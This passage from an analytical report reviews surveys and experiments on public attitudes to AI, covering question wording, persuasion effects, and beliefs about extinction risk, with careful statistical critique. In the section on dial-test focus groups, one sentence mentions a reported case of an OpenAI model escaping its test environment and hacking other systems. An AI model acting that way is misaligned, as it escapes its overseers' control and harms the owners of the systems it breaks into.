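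Language itself can't be the cause either. Many Danes read English easily, but 42% of Danes expect AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. English is an official language in Singapore and Kenya, where Gallup found that 89% and 87% of people, respectively, have positive feelings about AI. Concern in the four countries in YouGov's poll could just as well come from shared politics, labour laws or closeness to the American technology industry. No poll can separate these explanations with only four countries in the group.

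### Culture

Researchers often suggest that some cultures are more at ease with intelligent machines than others. East Asians were less worried about AI even before ChatGPT, which gives this idea some support. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. They also cite research in which Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it.

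It is harder to say which features of a culture matter. Dong and colleagues compared fear of AI in the six jobs with 11 national indices. Eight describe culture, including how religious a country is, how strictly it enforces social norms, and how individualistic it is. The other three are income, the rule of law, and a score for AI development. None of the 11 correlated significantly with fear in any of the jobs.

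This is weaker evidence against culture as an explanation than it might seem. With 20 countries, a correlation has to be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so moderate correlations could easily have been missed. Each index also reduces a society to one number. A country's experience with factory robots, or the kind of robots in its children's films, could matter a great deal without affecting its individualism score.

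### Comparing what a job needs with what AI can offer

Dong and colleagues' main idea is that people expect certain qualities of whoever does a particular job. People who think a doctor should be sincere and competent, for example, fear an AI doctor if they doubt that AI could be both. Because people in different countries expect different things of doctors and of AI, their fears should differ too.

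Participants first rated how much each of the six jobs requires eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job. All ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which the person rated AI at least as high as they thought the job required. If someone thinks a judge needs 95 for fairness, 90 for intelligence and 60 for warmth, and gives AI 70, 95 and 30, only intelligence counts as a match. The count runs from 0 to 8 and treats a shortfall of one point the same as a shortfall of 60.

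People with more matches were less afraid, as the researchers had predicted in a plan they registered before collecting the data. But the effect was tiny. Each extra match went with about 1 point less fear, and the number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers.

The number of matches predicted average fear much better than individual fear. The researchers averaged the number of matches and the level of fear for each job in each country, which gave 120 pairs of figures, and matches explained 40% of the variation in average fear. Averaging over 500 people cancels out most individual differences, so a relation that is very weak among individuals can be strong among group averages. The 40% is therefore a share of a small amount of variation, and using it to predict how afraid a particular person is would be another ecological fallacy.

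Average fear differs between countries by more than chance would produce, so the model has real differences to explain. To check this, the researchers made 20 artificial countries, each with 500 answers drawn at random from the whole survey. Across the six jobs, the variance in average fear was between 1.0 and 4.2 for the artificial countries, which reflects chance alone, and between 13.2 and 37.1 for the real ones. The differences between real countries are still small compared with those among individuals. The variance between the averages of random groups of 500 is the variance among individuals divided by 500, so a typical value of about 2 implies a variance of about 1,000 among individuals. Countries would then account for roughly 1% to 4% of the variation in fear, which is even less than in the ISSP.

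Much of the 40% also comes from people in different countries ranking the jobs similarly. People in all 20 countries feared AI judges most or second most, and in 17 countries they feared AI journalists least or second least. Giving each job its own baseline level of fear reduced the share that matches explained from 40% to 15%. The model also gives each country its own baseline, so it is better at predicting which jobs people in a country will least want AI to do than at explaining why Indians are more afraid than the Japanese overall.

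The model does not fit the three least fearful countries, China, Japan and Turkey, where fear did not fall as matches rose. Dong and colleagues reasonably say that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance, but these are the countries whose low fear most needs explaining. The model also substantially underestimates fear of AI judges, which suggests that people object to them for reasons other than missing traits. Some may think that only a human should be able to send someone to prison.

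Fear of AI seems to depend more on what people expect of a job than on what they think of AI. Among the country averages, job requirements alone explained 29% of the variation in fear, while ratings of AI's potential explained almost none. People in countries with high standards for doctors and judges may be more reluctant to replace them. But the researchers did not rule out that some countries have more people who give high ratings to everything, which would raise the averages for both job requirements and fear.

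The model plausibly explains part of why people in a given country accept AI in some jobs and reject it in others. It explains less about the general worry that Pew and Gallup measure. The researchers chose jobs that were likely to be controversial and asked only about fear, which may have made people sound more afraid than they are. They also didn't control for fear of losing one's job or for distrust of science, even though belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of attitudes to AI in the 24 countries Flanders and Nungsari studied.

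## Experiments that change what people are told about AI

Comparing countries, or people within one country, can't prove that alarming news makes people worry about AI. Some researchers test this by randomly assigning people different things to read.

### What random assignment can show

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 2,000 people, gives half of them an alarming article about AI, and then asks everyone whether AI worries them. The coin ignores age, schooling, politics and everything else about a person, so the two halves differ only by luck before the reading starts. If 50% of the readers and 42% of the others (the control group) are worried, the margin of error for the difference is

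1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58/1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The 8-point gap is well outside it, so the article almost certainly made some people worry who otherwise wouldn't have. A poll that found the same gap between people who happened to have read the article and people who hadn't could not support that conclusion, however large its sample.

Most experimenters question people within minutes of showing them a message, while it is fresh and some participants may be trying to give the answer they think the researchers want. Afterwards people forget, talk to friends and see other news. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives some idea of how quickly persuasion fades, although it covers British politics in general. UK adults discussed political opinions with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and a month later between 36% and 42% of the immediate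 change in their views remained. Reading a few headlines may well have a less lasting effect than a conversation.

### Politicians' promises about jobs

The largest experiment on AI messages is about the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy through an online survey company in October and early November 2024.

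The experiment began with a quiz that paid participants for right answers. Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by using prediction techniques, fewer than the third expected from random guessing among the three options. Many participants evidently believed that chatbots follow fixed rules or copy the human brain. Only about 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most people guessed too high.

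Each participant then read one of three statements by an invented politician or, in the control group, no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

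| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The margin of error for the first row is about 2.4 points, so the pessimistic statement clearly had an effect, but the effect of the optimistic one is barely distinguishable from chance. The statements changed the reasons people gave more than they changed what people wanted. They also did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, which fits the polls in which people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves.

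Support for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage, rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, so at least part of that effect must come from raising the subject, whatever the politician said about it.

### Why AI has not divided voters

Leaders of the main parties in all three countries had said little about AI on Facebook or in their election programmes. Battiston and colleagues suggest that they had little to gain from discussing it. Campaign messages on a polarising issue push people further in the direction they already lean, but the messages in this experiment mostly moved people away from their initial views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses, mostly if they started out optimistic. Parties also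 don't know yet who will gain or lose from AI, which gives them another reason to wait.

The petitions support this explanation less well. Participants could choose an optimistic, a balanced or a pessimistic petition. The balanced petition's share of willing signers grew after people read the optimistic or the balanced statement, which Battiston and colleagues count as a fall in polarisation. But its share grew mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the other two. After the balanced statement, willingness to sign fell by 3.4 points for the optimistic petition and 1.4 for the pessimistic one, and rose by only 1.3 points for the balanced one, which could be chance. The balanced petition's share rose from about 36% to 42%, but this looks more like lost interest than moderation.

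The pessimistic statement, the one most like what a worried campaigner would say, had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention. But the follow-up was probably too small to show that the effect had gone. With about 750 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 5 points. If 40% of the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect had survived, as in the British conversations, the follow-up would probably not have detected the remaining 2.7 points.

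Messages about the pace of change have a similarly limited effect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that transformative AI would cause job losses by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no such prediction. Taken together, the messages raised concern about unemployment, but the nearer dates generally raised it no more than 2060 did. The messages didn't change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

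People can also learn about AI by using it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK to use generative AI. Using it did not make people feel more at risk, and it made their attitudes to the technology more positive. This is the best evidence so far that using AI can improve people's opinion of it, though a short online exercise is very different from months of use at work.

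### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics argue that the debate on AI extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all through Prolific.

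Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the same newspaper style so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be. These ratings measure risk perception rather than concern.

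Headlines about extinction raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

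The results on distraction are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, headlines about extinction lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, about three of which would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistically significant. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could also be due to chance. That result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so if reading about extinction does reduce concern about present harms, the effect is probably small.

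However, the participants rated each risk separately, so they could give all of them high scores, whereas governments and newspapers have to choose which risks to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from other risks, but leaves open whether it affects research funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Experiments on newspaper readers cannot measure those effects.

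### Arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an experiment in which people read arguments that AI is dangerous, rather than headlines that only state it. The research group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely strip it of power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the probability again.

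In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%, presumably in percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. Even this small effect is uncertain, because if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur by chance about one time in 15.

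The arguments had mostly the opposite effect in the first round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each one. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Estimates rose on average only after AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. The rounds took place at different times with different people, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one, but it suggests that experiments with one-sided messages overstate how far opinion would move in a real debate, where opponents reply.

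AI Impacts included a decoy among its eleven arguments. It introduced the decoy as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but the only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated this argument the third most compelling, yet it was among the least effective at raising their estimates of the risk. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

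The argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, performed worst. A reader of the post plausibly suggested that people who had started with a much higher figure moved towards the experts' lower one. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and with about 45 people per argument, the order of the other arguments is not reliable. How people entered their estimates also affected the results, and the next section covers experiments on question format.

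### A talk at Harvard and other studies without a control group

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about a book he had co-written, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin interviewed him on stage and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same questions at the start and end of the event.

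About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move between the midpoints of those ranges. In both surveys, 61% chose the same range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

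The sample doesn't represent the public because the audience chose to attend. People who spend an evening at a talk on AI extinction are unusual, and their median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The before-and-after comparison also leaves out half the audience, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in another form.

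A more basic problem is that nobody knows what the same people would have answered without the talk. Sitting among worried people, hearing the question a second time or wanting to be polite to the speaker could all have raised the estimates. Kestin and Soares could have solved this by allocating seats by lottery and surveying both the winners and the losers. They acknowledge the self-selection and social pressure. They were also studying their own event, since one of them gave the talk and the other interviewed him.

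Kestin and Soares put most weight on the finding that newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk. Someone surprised by the arguments may have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce the same pattern.

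*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It mainly tested whether people's views change when an article describes AI in human terms, for example as "thinking". The human-like wording made little or no difference. The study's 815 American participants also included a separate group of 97 who read excerpts about catastrophic risks. This group came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing, but there was no clear evidence that they became more worried about humans losing control.

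Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after the reading, without using the other groups as a control. They also asked different questions about safety testing each time, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same.

Studies of this type can also report very large effects. *AI X-risk in the News* describes tests by the Existential Risk Observatory in which median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an article from *The Economist*. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, headlines about extinction raised a different rating on a ten-point scale by 0.31, which was not significant after correction. The gap may be partly because a full article persuades better than headlines, but it is probably also partly because the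 Observatory's tests had no control group.

### The messages people say would make them act

Campaigners often ask people directly which messages work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about the risks of AI, three for each of six themes. Each person did 15 rounds of MaxDiff, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

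Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper is openly intended to mobilise the public. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, since campaigners have good reason to find out which messages work. But Trippenbach and Scala wrote the messages themselves, and with only three per theme, one weak message can pull down a theme's average. Mental health's low average came mainly from a single message about an AI therapist.

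The test shows which messages people prefer. It can't show whether any of them changes minds, because there was no control group and people may choose a message as compelling because they already agree with it. In the AI Impacts survey, an argument about music did well on that measure. A message that comes last in a forced ranking may still have an effect.

Messages about jobs would not necessarily lead people to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition.

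Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about existential risk did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death, and partly because people respond to dangers they can picture. The second explanation fits their results better, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death, ranked higher.

Later focus groups support that second explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests in which Americans gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI. In July, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and participants took the risk of catastrophe much more seriously.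 Most had not heard of the incident. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation on 1,200 Americans, adds that fear and a credible message both help raise people's perception of the risk. Convincing people that regulation would work mattered even more for winning their support for it. A message can therefore frighten people without making them want a particular policy, as Menon and Zhang found with job losses.

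### How much one message moves, and where

In the randomised experiments, single messages mostly moved answers by a few percentage points or a fraction of a point on a rating scale. One article could not have produced the 14-point jump in American concern in 2023, but months of coverage might have. None of these experiments tested this, which would require varying what people read for weeks, for example by paying a random half of a sample to follow a particular news source, and continuing to interview them after the payments stopped.

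The experiments also covered very few countries. Most participants were American, and the rest were British, German or Italian. A study from the Existential Risk Observatory adds the Netherlands. In it, Alexia Georgiadis tested messages on the Dutch and American public, according to *Paper Summary*. All five countries are rich.

Messages might have larger effects where fewer people have heard much about AI, as in India, but there is little evidence for this. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views most, but Battiston and colleagues found that their statements had similar effects on people who knew little about AI and those who knew more.

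Responses to the same message may also differ between rich countries. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the rise could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries in general, and with so many comparisons a few large gaps will appear by chance. Still, the 8-point gap between Italy and Germany is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points, which is enough reason not to assume that a message tested on Americans would have the same effect in Brazil or Kenya.

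## Experiments that change the question

In spring 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked Americans whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. About ten weeks later, Pew Research Center (2025) found that five times as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. Opinion can't have changed that much in ten weeks, so the gap must come from the questions, the samples or both.

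### Two questions put to the same public

| | Ipsos, March–April 2025 | Pew, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | "Products and services using artificial intelligence" | Increased use of AI in daily life |
| What they were to say | Whether they agree that benefits exceed drawbacks | Whether it makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both |
| Judgement or feeling | Judgement | Feeling |
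| Sample | Online adults under 75 | Probability panel of all adults |
| Result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 50% concerned, 10% excited, 38% equally both |
| No answer either way | 17% | 1% |

Whether a question asks for a judgement or a feeling probably matters most. Ipsos also asked the same Americans how AI products made them feel, and 64% said nervous while 38% said excited. The sample and the agree-or-disagree format stayed the same, so neither can explain why people were evenly split on benefits but much more likely to feel nervous than excited. Many Americans seem to find AI both useful and unsettling.

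Answers also depend on what people are asked to judge, since someone can find a translation app useful and still think AI will be bad for the country. When Pew asked about society as a whole, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks as high or very high, and 25% said the same of its benefits. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 36% of respondents expected AI's drawbacks for society to outweigh its benefits, 25% expected the reverse, 20% expected them to be equal, and 19% didn't know.

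The five-to-one ratio also depends on Pew's middle option. If the 38% who chose it had instead had to choose between concern and excitement and had split evenly, 69% would have been concerned and 29% excited, or 2.4 to one. Pew's finding that excitement does not outweigh concern would hold even if all of them had picked excitement, because concern would still have been level or just ahead, at 50% to 48%.

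Survey researchers have long suspected that some people choose a neutral option to avoid thinking. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, left the neutral option out of its questionnaire for this reason, citing work by the psychologist Jon Krosnick. Leaving it out would do more harm in Pew's question, because "equally concerned and excited" accurately describes people who feel both.

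The best-known figures on public concern come from questions about feelings, which surveys also ask less often. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the public opinion questions asked for beliefs or evaluations.

### What people picture when they answer

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* offers another explanation for the gap. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults matched to the census, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured as AI. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools.

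People's answers depended more on whose interests they had weighed. Among those who had considered only what AI did for individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers, but its design can't show that because nobody assigned people to think about society. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its social effects, especially since the interviewer asked for their reasons after they had answered.

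The study also failed to reproduce the result it set out to explain. Of its respondents, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, compared with 42% and 41% in the Ipsos poll. Even if everyone in Second Raven's sample had thought about society and answered like the 36% who did, only 39% would have disagreed, still fewer than in the Ipsos poll. Differences in the samples or the answer options must account for part of the gap.

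Ipsos data from 30 countries provide better evidence that people's answers depend on what they are asked about. On average, 38% expected AI to improve their own job and 16% expected it to make their job worse, while 31% expected AI to improve their country's job market and 35% expected it to make that market worse.

A probability sample could show how much people's mental picture of AI matters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked its American panel to name the first type of AI that came to mind, and then asked about AI's impact on society and on them personally. Analysts could use these answers to repeat Second Raven's comparison with ten times as many people, but they would still need to randomise the question to establish causation.

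Pollsters can also influence what respondents picture by defining AI for them. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's definition may have made people imagine something hostile.

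That is plausible, but the two polls differed in other ways. Monmouth's response scale had fewer gradations, and 46% of its respondents expected equal good and harm, compared with 19% in the later poll. Even if those 27 extra points had all moved to "more good", Monmouth's figure would have been only 36%. The samples also differed. When the two organisations asked almost the same question about a federal agency for AI, support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities'. Differences in scale and sample, rather than the definition, could together account for most of the 39-point gap.

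FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) first surveyed 250 people to see how they defined AI, so that later experiments could use the same definition. Its researchers had already found that the public understood AI poorly.

### AI, robots and machine learning

In a split-ballot experiment, random groups get different wordings of the same question. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, included several in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. In one, people saw a list of ten technologies and were asked which ones used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with only one of the four terms shown to each person. The term made a significant difference to the answers for nine of the ten technologies. People who saw "automation" selected about one more technology on average than people who saw "AI".

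The label had much less effect on what people wanted done. In another experiment, the Centre asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, and found no significant difference in agreement. One reason may be that about 82% of Americans agreed with the version about AI and robots, which left little room for a label to raise the figure.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes experiments that used ten names for software that makes or supports decisions, such as whom to hire. The researchers argue that "automated system" may sound less advanced than "artificial intelligence", and that this could affect how much people trust the software.

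The 2018 survey's most relevant comparison for advanced AI was not randomised. The Centre asked everyone about developing AI and about developing "high-level machine intelligence". Average support for the latter was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in four choosing the next lower answer. The two answers had a correlation of 0.61, so most people who supported one supported the other. If the gap has persisted since 2018, polls about "AI" probably overstate support for building much more capable systems.

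### Statements that invite agreement

Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by Krosnick that the effect is around 10%.

If one in ten Americans had agreed with the Ipsos statement automatically, the other 90% would account for only 32 of the 42 points of agreement. Among that 90%, 32/0.9 ≈ 36% would have agreed and 41/0.9 ≈ 46% disagreed, a ten-point lead for drawbacks despite the even split overall. Ipsos could test for automatic agreement by giving a random half of its sample the reverse statement, that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits.

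Acquiescence could also inflate the number of people who seem to have mixed feelings. In India, 65% agreed that AI products make them nervous and 65% agreed that AI products make them excited, so at least 30% agreed with both. These people may feel both, or they may tend to agree with most statements.

Agreement with a survey statement is not very informative when almost nobody would object to it. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 92% of the Europeans it surveyed agreed that AI should be carefully managed, which few people would dispute. The figure does not show whether respondents want a licensing system, a ban or a voluntary code.

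The best-known statement of this kind comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. In May 2023 it published a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kestin and Soares compare three groups who have since responded to the sentence:

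| Group | Year | People asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates (Harvard Undergraduate Association) | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, before it began | 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The 70% measures prompted agreement, not the share of Americans who fear extinction. The sentence presents the risk as given, lists it alongside two dangers people already recognize, and mentions no cost. In April 2023, three months before the voters' poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% picked AI.

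The students may have been less inclined to agree with whatever they were shown, or they may have expected to benefit from AI. They may also have thought more about the subject, although the audience at the talk presumably had too. We cannot separate these explanations using the three polls. The 53-point range shows that identical wording does not make polls of different groups comparable.

### The 2023 test of a six-month pause

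Wording sometimes matters much less than critics expect. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. When YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about it, 69% supported a pause. The question mentioned the signatories and their fears but no opposing argument, so YouGov ran a second poll on 7–11 April, randomly giving each of 1,000 people one of three wordings. Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral wording later that month.

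| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | Only the proposal | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter, its fears and critics' replies | 60% | 20% | 75% |
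| Rethink Priorities | "Some" leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

The three wordings in YouGov's second poll produced almost the same result. But each wording was given to about 333 people, so the margin of error for comparing two of them is about 7 points, and the poll could have missed a moderate effect.

Support for the same wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger gap than any between the three wordings. The first poll took place shortly after the letter, when it was in the news. Before the question about support, the first poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while the second asked about the end of humanity, which might have been expected to raise support. News coverage therefore seems a likelier cause than question order. Small differences between the samples may also have contributed, since the second poll included only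 US citizens.

Rethink Priorities' lower figure is partly due to its neutral option, which 20% chose. But even among people who took a side, support was lower than in any of YouGov's versions. Pollsters could therefore have reported support anywhere from a bare majority to more than two-thirds, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every version.

Critics of regulation increasingly argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most still preferred stricter regulation. Change Research did not randomise the wording, so its poll can't show how many people the argument persuaded.

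### Naming a danger and choosing a feeling

Concern usually rises when a question names a specific danger. In its second 2023 poll, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. Nobody should be less concerned about extinction in general than about one way it could happen. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

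Question order made no visible difference. YouGov's first poll asked about extinction right after mentioning the letter's warnings, and 46% were concerned, the same share as in its second poll. The second poll dropped the warnings, added eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Because YouGov made all these changes at once, some of their effects may have cancelled each other out.

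People raise a danger on their own less often than they endorse it when a survey names it. In June 2025, Pew asked half its sample to rate AI's risks and asked those who rated them high to give the main reason in their own words. The most common reason in that group was that AI makes people dependent or lazy (22%). Losing control of AI or AI taking over was mentioned by 17%, and job losses by 9%. Since 57% of adults rated the risks high, about 10% of all adults volunteered loss of control and 5% volunteered jobs. When Pew asked directly about jobs in 2024, 64% expected AI to reduce them. Pew's open question asked only for the main reason, which probably lowers the 10% and 5% figures, although some people gave more than one.

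Near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry", "fear" and "discomfort" can also produce different answers, according to *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. That summer, Pew found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people in Pew's majority probably don't think about AI often.

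Pew's question also doesn't offer an answer for people who are merely wary. When YouGov (2026) let Americans select as many feelings as they liked, the most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Some people who tell Pew they are concerned might call themselves cautious if that were an option.

### Time horizons and probabilities

People's forecasts of AI's effect on jobs hardly depend on how far ahead they are asked to look. In the 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI randomly assigned respondents to a question about the effect in 10, 20 or 50 years, or with no date, and found no significant differences in their answers. In the more recent experiment by Menon and Zhang, nearer dates for job losses also generally did not raise concern more than distant ones. People may be giving their general opinion of AI and ignoring the date.

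The time frame matters more in questions about extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In YouGov's poll, which set no time limit, 44% thought it was at least somewhat likely. The response scales differ, but journalists who leave out the time frame could report any of these figures as the share of Americans who expect AI to end humanity.

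Some people may also hide such beliefs to avoid ridicule, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans held them. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% of respondents reported the 10-year belief themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their belief, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

The answer format also matters. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 could type any probability, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%. Kestin and Soares adapted the question for their audience and offered seven ranges, five of which start at 20% or higher. Someone unsure may choose the middle range, labelled as roughly a coin flip, but might type a much smaller number into an empty box. Their audience's median was ten times as high, and Kestin and Soares list the format as one possible reason, along with self-selection and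 an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The AI Impacts experiment also pointed to an effect of format.

### Which findings survive rewording

More Americans report negative feelings about AI than positive ones in every question format covered here that measured both. Pew found this with a forced comparison and Ipsos with separate statements, and Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement in March. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports the same pattern in Britain, where 62% are nervous about AI products and 29% are excited. The size of the American lead differs by format, at five to one in Pew's figures and less than two to one in Ipsos's.

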